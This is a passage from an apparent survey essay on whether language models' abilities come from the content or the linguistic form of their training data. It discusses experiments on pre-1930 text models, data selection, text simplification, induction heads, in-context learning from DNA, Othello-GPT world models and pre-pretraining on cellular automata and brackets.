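where "mod 26" means that counting returns to a after z. The model had to write the function that decodes the message, and it correctly produced (x − 5) mod 26.

Levine and colleagues say this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions, even though the model changed only one character. They may be right, but a model given a nearly complete answer and a hundred attempts could also find the minus sign by trying small variations. Letter-shifting ciphers and inverse functions were well known long before 1930, so under either explanation the model may have taken a method from its training text and applied it in a notation that was new to it.

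Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, points out that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without any problem, and concludes that Talkie can't, "not really". If so, the written culture of 1930 gave Talkie less general ability than it gave people. But the comparison is unfair, because the person would have weeks of lessons and practice, while Talkie had a few examples in a prompt.

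A developer who goes by ricdomolm soon fine-tuned Talkie on 100,000 records of step-by-step work on software problems, according to the model's description, *talkie-1930-coder*. The developer then tested the model on 446 problems from SWE-bench, which involve fixing real faults in software projects. Over five runs, it solved an average of 4.48% of them, with between 16 and 23 correct fixes in each run. *talkie-web-coder* reports that Talkie's modern twin, which was trained on web text, solved 5.75% after matching fine-tuning. Both scores are low, but they differ by only about 1.3 percentage points, even though Talkie's original training text contained almost nothing about computers.

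This result is less informative than it looks, because fine-tuning on so many examples can teach a narrow skill even to a network with no pretraining. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that, after heavy fine-tuning on mathematics, a network with 1.5 billion weights and no pretraining solved 74% of a standard set of 500 problems and averaged 25% on harder competition problems. Pretrained models of the same size did only 10 to 20% better. However, the networks without pretraining did poorly when researchers fine-tuned them on mathematics and tested them on programming, or the reverse.

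Ricdomolm's two models may thus score alike because they learned most of their programming from the same 100,000 records. Finding out what the text of 1930 contributed would require training a network from scratch on those records. The mathematics experiment supports the content explanation for single skills, since worked solutions were enough to produce one. It does not settle where general ability comes from, because the networks had seen only one subject. Their lack of breadth could be due to either a lack of language or a lack of varied content.

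### Selecting, adding and removing content

Developers can also change content by choosing which modern web pages to train a model on. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu this way (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They used a Llama model to rate a sample of web pages for educational value, then trained a smaller program to predict the ratings and used it to discard about 92% of FineWeb. A model trained on the remaining pages scored 57% on ARC, against 46% for a model trained on the same amount of unselected text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, selection raised the score from 33% to 37%.

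The content explanation predicts this improvement, and eleven points on ARC is a large gain from a change in training text. But the instructions for rating pages focused on what schoolchildren learn, and ARC tests school science, so the selection favored pages relevant to the test. Educational pages also differ from other pages in wording. They define their terms and explain one step at a time, which online shop pages usually don't need to do.

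Code contains many methods but few facts about the world. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) found that adding code to pretraining raised scores for reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and for world knowledge by up to 4.2%, relative to text alone. The improvement in world knowledge is hard to attribute to facts in the code. Code may give models practice in following exact steps or tracking what each name stands for.

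*MathaMAGICal* (2026) gives a clearer example of indirect benefit. It pretrained small models, with 86 million weights, on either code or web text that left out arithmetic, then trained both kinds on mathematics for the same 800 steps. The model that began with code answered 130 of 200 new problems correctly, while the one that began with web text answered 26. Since neither had seen arithmetic during pretraining, code apparently made the model quicker to learn it. The reason could be the methods in code or the strict structure of its sequences, and this comparison can't separate the two.

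The timing of worked solutions in training also matters. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing whether a model needs a command of language before it can benefit from them. The researchers trained a model with 150 million weights on a mix of worked mathematical solutions and more general text about mathematics. They kept the total number of solutions fixed but introduced them either at the start or after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 of the 10,000 training steps. The later the solutions came, the worse the model predicted the answers to GSM8K's word problems. At least in mathematics, then, learning from general text first gave no advantage. Early solutions may even help a model make sense of the general text.

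Removing one subject from the training text shows whether other abilities depend on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to build openly released models that could not help anyone make biological weapons. They filtered documents related to such weapons out of the pretraining text and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted relearning it, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

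The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so they had evidently learned to read and apply technical biology without learning these particular facts. This supports a distinction between stored facts and the ability to reason with them, and it fits the form explanation fairly well. A defender of the content explanation can answer that the models had read a great deal of other biology, and other writing about how to think through technical problems. The experiment removed a small part of the record, and the rest may have been a good enough substitute.

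### The same content in simpler words

An experiment on wording should keep the content the same, which is hard to do with texts that different people wrote for different purposes. For example, Ameeta Agrawal and Suresh Singh found in a 2023 experiment that models trained on Wikipedia did better than models trained on children's books. Velasco and Roque point out in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) that those two sources differ in subject as well as difficulty.

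Velasco and Roque instead used two versions of the same text. They had a Llama model rewrite 2 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, paragraph by paragraph, in shorter sentences and more common words. In their example, "As the sunset cast its warm orange glow over Manila Bay" becomes "The sunset gave Manila Bay a warm, orange light." The simplified version had 1.71 billion tokens and about half as many different words. They then trained models of six sizes, from 28 million to 500 million weights, on each version.

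After fine-tuning on seven language-understanding tasks, the average scores of models trained on the two versions never differed by more than 0.8 points. With 500 million weights, for example, the model trained on the original text scored 71.2 and the one trained on the simplified text scored 70.8. A network of that size with no pretraining scored 62.5. Pretraining therefore helped, and the simplified text worked about as well as the original.

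Small differences appeared on tests without fine-tuning. The table averages the results over the six sizes of model.

| Test | What it measures | Chance | Original text | Simplified text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | 50% | 70.7% | 70.8% |
| BLiMP Supplement | Further tests of grammar and dialogue | 50% | 60.4% | 62.0% |
| EWoK | Basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 54.4% | 53.9% |
| Entity Tracking | What a box contains after several moves | 20% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
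| ARC-Easy | School science | 25% | 38.7% | 35.9% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 25% | 27.9% | 27.7% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 50% | 58.4% | 58.9% |

Models trained on the simplified text did slightly better on the grammar supplement, and models trained on the original did better on science and on tracking objects. Both kinds of model scored around 21% on the harder ARC questions, a little below chance, so those scores can't show whether wording matters. Vaira and colleagues likewise found that training on the *Britannica* gave better Entity Tracking scores than training on the simpler BabyLM collection, and they got the same result with a different random start. But Entity Tracking scores are erratic here too. Velasco and Roque's model trained on the original text scored 29.7% with 256 million weights and 20.8% with 500 million.

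Velasco and Roque suggest that the breadth of knowledge in a text may matter more than its complexity. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not vary breadth, so the experiment can't show that it matters more. The simplified text was still good English that could teach grammar and the meanings of thousands of ordinary words, so a defender of the form explanation would also expect it to work well. The experiment mainly shows that models can learn without elaborate prose.

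The rewriting also removed some content. In another of Velasco and Roque's examples, a person describes sitting in their office, feeling bad about not having objected to a man's comments. The simplified version leaves out the office and the fact that the commenter was a man. On an automatic measure, 79% of the rewritten paragraphs scored at least 80% for similarity in meaning to the original, so many details could still have been lost. Such losses could explain the lower score on ARC-Easy, but the difference is small, and among the models with 124 million weights, the one trained on the simplified text scored slightly higher.

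Reducing the number of weights raised perplexity much less for models trained on the simplified text than for models trained on the original. Each model was tested on the kind of text it was trained on, so the result shows that simple text is easier to predict with few weights, not that the small models learned more about the world.

### Rephrased and shuffled text

Rewriting training text can speed up learning when the original is messy. For *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a language model paraphrase web pages in styles such as Wikipedia's or a question-and-answer format. New models trained on a mixture of the original pages and the paraphrases learned about three times as fast as models trained on the original pages alone. With equal computation, they also averaged more than two points higher in accuracy across 13 question-answering tasks.

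This result is mostly evidence about how easily a model can extract content, even though the paraphrases were supposed to differ from the pages only in wording. A model can learn a fact more easily from a page that states it clearly, without menus and advertisements around it. Turning pages into questions and answers also gives a model practice with the format of the tests. The paraphrasing model was trained on far more text than the pages it rewrote, so it may have added facts or cleared up confusions using what it had learned. Velasco and Roque's simplified text has the same weakness.

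Shuffling the words is a much harsher change. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order. From "bicycle the stole thief a", a model can learn that thieves, bicycles and stealing go together, but not that the thief did the stealing. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary sentences from GLUE and similar tasks. On most tasks, the shuffled models scored only a few points below a normal one, but they did much worse at judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

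Sinha and colleagues concluded that much of the success of models like RoBERTa comes from learning which words occur together. A broader conclusion would be that if a model can do without word order, much of grammar seems unnecessary for these tasks, which would count against the form explanation. However, fine-tuning gave the models trained on shuffled text thousands of ordinary sentences, from which they could have learned some word order before the test.

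Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter*, found that the shuffled models retained information about the original word order. This was partly because the earlier researchers had shuffled whole words before cutting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together and in sequence. They also found that a variety of tasks outside GLUE require information about word order, often more than fine-tuning can supply.

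Shuffling is therefore a poor way to hold content constant. From a list of the words in a chemistry textbook, a reader could tell which topics the book covers but not how to balance an equation. Methods depend on the order of their steps, and most facts depend on who did what to whom. The experiment separates associations between words from nearly everything else in a text, including most of its cultural content. Researchers who train models on "impossible" languages rearrange text in more orderly ways to find out which patterns models learn easily.

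### What each change isolates

Each of these experiments changes more than one thing. The table lists each experiment's intended change and the most important changes that come with it.

| Experiment | Intended change | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Old text in place of web text | Everything written since the cutoff | Scanning errors, style, mix of subjects |
| Selecting educational pages | More facts and explanations | Clearer wording, closer match to the tests |
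| Adding code | More exact methods | Stricter sequence structure |
| Removing one subject | The facts of that subject | Very little, but most methods remain |
| Simplifying text | Sentence structure and vocabulary | Lost details, fewer tokens |
| Rephrasing web pages | Style and format | Less clutter, possible additions by the rewriting model |
| Shuffling words | Word order | Most facts and methods |

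The sizes of these effects do not show whether content matters more than wording, because there is no common scale for comparing changes in content with changes in wording. Selecting educational pages raised the score on ARC by eleven points, while simplifying the text lowered the score on ARC-Easy by only three. But the selection discarded nine pages in ten, and the simplification replaced English with easier English. The models also differed in size and in the amount of text they were trained on.

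The experiments do support the more limited conclusion that, within ordinary English, word choice and sentence patterns make little difference to what small models can do, while subject matter clearly affects what models know and how quickly they learn particular skills. This is consistent with the form explanation, because every model except those trained on shuffled text had plenty of well-formed language to learn from. Even the most heavily filtered texts contained explanations, arguments and plans on many subjects, so no model came close to learning English without cultural content.

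## In-context learning and world models without language

Some networks trained on DNA, numbers or lists of game moves, without any sentences, develop two abilities that people often credit to language. One is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The other is building a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produced the data.

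### How a network continues a pattern

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads let each token draw on information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a kind of attention head called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more probable as the next one. If the prompt is R K T V R, for example, an induction head makes K more probable.

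| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | R | K | T | V | R |
| Copy of the token before | none | R | K | T | V |

An attention head in an early layer fills in the bottom row by copying the previous token into each position. To predict what follows the final R, an induction head in a later layer searches the bottom row for an R and finds it at position 2. The token at that position is K, so the head raises the probability of K. After K, the same steps lead to T, and the network can repeat the whole string this way.

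Induction heads work whatever the tokens are. Olsson and colleagues identify them by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice, so neither grammar nor facts can help. Early in training, models suddenly become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and induction heads form at the same time. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement shifted to that point too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

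For large models, their evidence was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later removed all the induction heads from three language models and tested the models on artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. One with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

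Literal copying can't complete a prompt such as "maison, house; chat, cat; chien", because the right continuation, "dog", appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads also complete looser patterns by matching tokens that are similar instead of identical, but the model still needs to have learned what "chien" means.

### Learning a rule from pairs of numbers

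In-context learning can go well beyond copying even when the training data contains no text. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on lists of inputs and outputs. Each list followed its own hidden rule of the form

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀,

where the input x is a set of twenty numbers and the coefficients w₁ to w₂₀ stay the same throughout the list. With only two numbers per input, the examples might be (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −2. The coefficients are then 3 and −2, so the output for (2, 1) is 4. With twenty coefficients, it takes twenty examples to pin down the rule.

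Garg and colleagues compared the transformer with least squares, a standard statistical method that is optimal for this problem. They measured error on a scale where always answering zero would score about 1. After twenty examples, least squares had no error and the transformer had an error of 0.02. After forty, the transformer's error fell to 0.0006. Its training had included 32 million rules, but reusing the closest of them would have left an error of about 0.2, so the network must have learned a way to work out new rules.

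However, the transformer was trained only on such exercises. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to learn from examples without any text, but not that it would acquire this ability as a by-product of other training, as language models do.

### Which properties of the data matter

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for properties of training data that produce in-context learning as a by-product. They trained networks on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with numerical labels, followed by a ninth character whose label the network had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorizing the labels.

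Some sequences were "bursty": the same characters appeared several times close together. In these, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could use the label given earlier in the sequence instead of a memorized one. The researchers then tested the network on characters that were not in its training data, labeled 0 or 1 at random. Memorized labels could not help, and guessing would score 50%.

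Networks developed in-context learning only if the training data had both bursts and many rare characters. More bursty sequences and an increase from 100 to 1,600 different characters both improved the ability. Sequences of characters drawn uniformly at random did not produce it. Text has both properties. The word "octopus" may appear thirty times in one article and not at all in the next thousand, and most words in a language are rare.

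Most of the networks either looked back or memorized, but did not do both well. Chan and colleagues then made some characters more common than others, so that the frequency of the x-th most common character was proportional to

1 / x^α.

With α = 0, all characters are equally common. Networks trained on bursty data of this kind used earlier examples in the context but did not memorize characters. With α = 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the most common one, and the tenth appears a tenth as often. Networks trained on this data memorized the common characters and still used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this pattern, with α close to 1.

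These results suggest that text is good training data partly because of when and how often its words appear, regardless of what they mean. The design of the network matters too, since recurrent networks, an older type, were trained on the same data and never learned to look back at earlier examples. The experiment is somewhat artificial because every training sequence consisted of labeled examples followed by a question.

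### In-context learning from DNA

DNA is a more natural test. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) studies Evo2, a model trained to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence (A, C, G or T). The largest version of Evo2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each one letter. The paper compares Evo2 with Qwen3, a family of language models. The largest Qwen3 model it uses has 14 billion weights and took a similar amount of computation to train.

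The researchers wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight binary digits. One rule reverses the string, so 10110101 becomes 10101101. For Evo2, they replaced the digits with two DNA letters chosen at random for each prompt. If G stands for 1 and A for 0, the same example becomes GAGGAGAG followed by GAGAGGAG. For Qwen3, they used two random digits, such as 7 and 4. Each model had to infer the rule from the examples and apply it to a new string.

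Both families improved with more examples. Their accuracy after n examples roughly followed

accuracy = a + b · log n,

so each doubling of the examples added about the same number of percentage points. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% of the answers right and the largest Qwen3 model about 35%. Always giving the most common output in the prompt did worse than either.

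Training on DNA does not necessarily teach in-context learning better than training on text. With only eight attempts per rule, the largest Evo2 model copied a string unchanged five times (62.5%) and Qwen3 once (12.5%). Qwen3 copied strings easily when arrows and line breaks separated the examples, and its scores rose sharply when the prompts used actual 0s and 1s, which appeared in its training text. The test's long strings of a few symbols also look more like DNA than like prose. Breslow and colleagues present their result as proof that Evo2 can learn in context, not that it does so better than models trained on text.

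A larger study supports this. In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) used 100 rules of the same kind, made 128 attempts per rule and added a control in which they shuffled the outputs in the prompt so that most no longer matched their inputs. Shuffling should lower the score of a model that infers the rule, but not of one that only picks up which outputs are common. The table shows the results with the largest number of examples they gave each model, which was between 31 and 64.

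| What the model learned to predict | Correct examples | Shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text (Qwen3) | 30.0% | 16.1% |
| DNA (Evo2) | 33.2% | 15.2% |
| Proteins | 26.4% | 16.5% |
| Images | 43.5% | 18.3% |
| Measurements over time | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Sequences of whole numbers | 48.1% | 16.7% |

All six models used the correct pairs. Their scores can't be used to rank the kinds of data, because each model's training suits some rules better than others. The whole-number sequences came from an encyclopedia compiled by mathematicians, so the model trained on them learned from human culture. Part of the measurement data was synthetic. DNA and proteins are the clearest cases of data from outside human culture, because nobody wrote them.

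In five of the six models (all but the image model), correct examples tended to help most with the same rules. This may mean that these models learned similar mechanisms. But neither study checked its models for induction heads, and Evo2 is not a pure transformer, so its mechanism could be different.

Training on structured data does not always produce in-context learning. A model trained on chess games gained nothing from correct examples, and one trained on piano performances gained about one percentage point. Chess games and piano music are both products of human culture, which suggests that data's cultural origin is not enough to produce the ability. But these two models had only about 50 million weights each, and the chess prompts contained at most eight examples. Breslow and colleagues also warn that a model may fail only because nobody has found the right prompt.

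### Reading a game board inside a network

Keeping track of the board helps in predicting legal moves in a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs that may have changed color several times.

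Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only lists of squares such as "F4", with no rules, no picture of the board, and no statement that B4 is next to C4. When it predicted the next move in new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the full set of test games was still 0.02%.

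They then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. At each layer, Othello-GPT represents the game so far as a list of 512 numbers, which the probes used to predict whether a given square was black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights misclassified roughly 26%.

These probes were themselves small neural networks, so they might have worked out the board instead of reading it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the 512 numbers, were wrong about more than 20% of the squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found that linear probes work well if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This makes sense because a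 network that predicts moves for both sides can use the same procedure for each if it represents the board from the point of view of whoever moves next.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) confirmed that such a probe reads 99% of squares correctly. The probe made up 92% of the difference between a crude guess, which assumes that no disc ever changes color, and a perfect reading. Othello-GPT therefore represents the effects of captures as well as which squares are occupied.

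A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues checked this by editing the internal board. For example, they might choose a white disc on E6 and adjust the 512 numbers until the probe reported a black one. If x is the list of numbers and B′ the board with the changed disc, each adjustment is

x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. The researchers made these changes in several successive layers and let the network finish its calculation. They then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

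Across 1,000 edited positions, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its predictions from before the edit were scored against the new board. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network can't have memorized moves for these impossible boards, so it must have used its internal board to predict legal moves.

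Othello-GPT had to infer the rules of Othello from lists of random moves that did not include them. The rules are arguably cultural content, since people invented the game, but inferring them this way is different from learning what other people worked out and wrote down.

### Whether the internal map is coherent

*MetaOthello* (2026) describes a common definition of a world model, which is a representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, such as the board. A stricter test is whether the network behaves consistently, as if there were a single board or map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of such consistency. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal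 move without tracking the board.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as north or southeast. The first test checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The second checked whether, when two routes lead to different places, the network distinguished the continuations that are possible from only one of them. The table gives the average scores, where 100% is perfect.

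| Training routes | Number of routes | Same place | Different places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, allowing for traffic | 31 million | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 91 million | 50% | 100% |

All three networks chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. But the map that the researchers drew from the random-route network's routes included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips when there were no detours. When the researchers added detours by replacing 1% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, it completed 66%.

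Training on language did not prevent this kind of inconsistency. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles involving three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring 21% on the same-place test.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random routes and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's location correctly at least nine times out of ten. They also edited the location, much as Li and colleagues had edited the Othello board. When they changed it to an intersection next to the destination, the network chose the turn leading from that intersection to the destination in 93% of 200 trials.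 It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they inserted a randomly chosen intersection instead.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails because it loses track of which intersection it is at. It represents about 4,500 intersections with only 1,600 numbers, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. Late in a long trip, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the network may act as if it were at a different intersection. When the researchers strengthened that signal, the share of trips without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In the pairs of routes they examined, the network had located the shared intersection correctly even when it failed the same-place test.

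This reply is convincing for the network trained on random routes. An inaccurate map reconstructed from the network's behavior does not prove that its internal map is inaccurate, though its directions would still be unreliable. The reply does not hold for the network trained on shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections.

Random data also worked better in Othello. Vafa and colleagues report that the Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both of their tests, while one trained on human championship games did poorly. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games show less of what the rules allow. But the championship collection contained only about 140,000 games, and its smaller size could explain much of the difference. At least in this comparison, the greater skill in the human games did not make up for their smaller number.

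The training goal also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state. The map drawn from its routes was more consistent, and the network scored 71% on a version of the same-place test.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Accurate predictions can also come without the physical law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

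F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The predicted forces were poor. The researchers searched for formulas to describe them and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(e^m₂)), which does not depend on distance. By contrast, a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

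That comparison is not entirely fair, because the comparison model received each planet's mass directly. A heavier planet is subject to a greater force, but its mass is hard to infer from its positions because it follows nearly the same path around a sun as a lighter planet would. This can't fully explain the result, though, because the transformer also did badly on our own solar system after training on some of the true forces there.

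*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) repaired the orbit model by building three assumptions into its design and training. When the repaired model could use a long series of past positions, it learned something like Kepler's account, which describes the shape of the whole orbit. With only a few recent positions, it learned something like Newton's, which works from the forces at each moment. Both accounts predict orbits well, so which one the model learned depended not just on predictive accuracy but on choices made by researchers who already knew the physics.

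### Why these abilities stay narrow

A model can learn in context and track a hidden state without training on words or recorded human knowledge. This counts against any version of the form explanation that treats these abilities as special products of language. It also supports the idea that training on structured sequences can teach a model some of the mechanisms that language models use.

But none of these networks has general ability. Othello-GPT can't play chess or answer a question about Othello. Evo2 can infer a rule for reversing a string, but only if someone writes the string in letters of DNA. Breslow and colleagues mention another network, trained on exercises with linear and cosine functions, that failed when a rule combined the two. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) allows that Othello-GPT may understand its world, if understanding means using a representation of the board to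 predict moves, but limits that understanding to Othello.

A network trained on Othello moves can fail even at a new task about the same game. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello transformers on small sets of boards with arbitrary labels, then checked whether two lists of moves leading to the same board got the same answer. The answers matched 70% of the time for a pretrained transformer and 71% for one that had not been pretrained. The pretrained network tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. It had learned to distinguish boards mainly when its original task required it. Text may produce broader abilities partly because predicting it involves many different tasks.

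Many uses of in-context learning also need knowledge that the mechanism does not supply. For example, a model can continue "ant 6, horse 4, spider" correctly only if it knows how many legs a spider has. Breslow and colleagues left out tasks such as naming a country's capital because they need this kind of knowledge. A defender of the content explanation can therefore accept that a network learns from examples after training on DNA, and still think that general ability requires the facts and methods in text.

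These experiments leave open whether a network that first learns such patterns then learns language faster or better.

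## Training on abstract patterns before text

Some researchers train a model on abstract patterns before text, and call the first stage pre-pretraining. If a model that has seen only brackets or grids of numbers then learns English faster, part of what models normally learn from text may require neither words nor facts.

### Early experiments with music and nonsense

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on various kinds of data and tested them on Spanish. Before the test, they trained new embeddings for each network, the lists of numbers that represent words at its input, on Spanish text. They froze all its other weights, so the network had to relate Spanish words to one another using what it had learned from the earlier data.

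| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random Spanish words, at their usual frequencies | 493 |
| Classical piano music | 256 |
| Pairs of numbers that nest like brackets | 171 |
| Pairs of numbers that may cross | 170 |
| Java code without comments | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Training on music before text cut perplexity by almost half compared with training on random words. Training on number pairs, which unlike music are not a product of human culture, helped more. Nesting the pairs made no difference, so the useful skill may have been looking back for a number that still lacked its partner.

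All twelve human languages in the experiment, even Turkish, whose grammar is very unlike that of Spanish, worked better than any of the other data. The languages share general features of grammar, and their texts also shared subject matter because they all came from Wikipedia. But networks did better when the grammar of their first language was closer to that of Spanish, which suggests that grammar accounts for some of the advantage.

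Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, pretrained models on documents made of random strings of characters. The models later summarized real documents nearly as well as models pretrained on real text. Krishna and colleagues left open whether knowledge explained the small gap. Summarization may be an unusually easy case, because a model can take most of what it needs from the document it is summarizing.

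### Learning from cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes in steps, with each cell's next state depending on the cells around it. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used 12-by-12 grids with opposite edges joined and ten possible states per cell. A small neural network computed each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbors. The researchers gave this network new random weights for every sequence, so each followed a different rule.

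To turn the grids into tokens, they divided each one into 36 patches of 2 by 2 cells. If the states in a patch are a, b, c and d, its token is

a + 10b + 100c + 1,000d,

so a patch containing 3, 0, 7 and 1 becomes token 1703. There are 10,000 possible patches. With a marker at each end, a grid takes up 38 tokens, and a sequence of 2,048 tokens holds about 53 successive grids.

Some random rules produce grids that hardly change. To exclude these, Lee and colleagues compressed each sequence with gzip, a file-compression program, and kept it only if the compressed version was more than half the original size.

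A 4 surrounded by 2s might turn into a 7 in one sequence and a 1 in the next, so memorizing the first result doesn't help. To predict well, a model has to compare successive grids, infer the sequence's rule, and apply it to arrangements it has not yet seen. This is in-context learning, and a model can't use facts or word associations in its place.

After 164 million such tokens, the researchers replaced the model's input and output layers and pretrained it on ordinary data. The table shows the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion weights. Every first stage in the table used the same number of tokens.

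| Main training data | No first stage | Automata first | Brackets first | Web text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, 9 billion tokens | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion tokens | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |
| Code, 13 billion tokens | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

Training on automata first lowered perplexity by 4 to 6%. For a model with 3 billion weights, perplexity was still about 6% lower after 98 billion tokens of educational web pages. These percentages make the gain look larger than it is, because perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error. On web pages, the error fell from 2.69 to 2.63, or about 2%.

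Lee and colleagues also first trained some models on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, almost ten times the number of automaton tokens. The models that began with automata still finished with about 5% lower perplexity. The researchers suggest that early training on text mostly teaches shallow, local patterns, whereas each automaton sequence requires the model to infer a new rule.

But in the table, a first stage of web text did nothing for later prediction of web pages, although more text of a similar kind should help at least a little. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) point to a likely reason in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They found that restarting the training procedure between the two stages, as earlier studies did, harms a model that trains on text throughout. The automata may therefore have outperformed a weakened version of ordinary training.

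Gains on reasoning tests were smaller or less consistent. On GSM8K, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score with one attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%. The model apparently answered more of the questions correctly at least once, but did not give correct answers more often overall. The first stage made no significant difference on HumanEval.

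### Brackets, sorting and logic

The choice of pattern matters. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared strictly nested brackets, such as `([{}])`, with brackets that may cross, such as `([{])}`. Both helped models learn English, and crossing brackets helped more. Copied strings such as `123123` made later prediction of text worse, as did random strings. Too much bracket training also did harm. With the best amount, a model with a billion weights needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match one that had trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text, a saving of

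1 − 1.10 / 1.63 = 33%.

Hu and colleagues also made imitation sequences that resembled the bracket data only in how often single symbols, pairs or triples occur. These worked less well than real brackets, so the bracket-matching rule contributed something beyond the frequencies.

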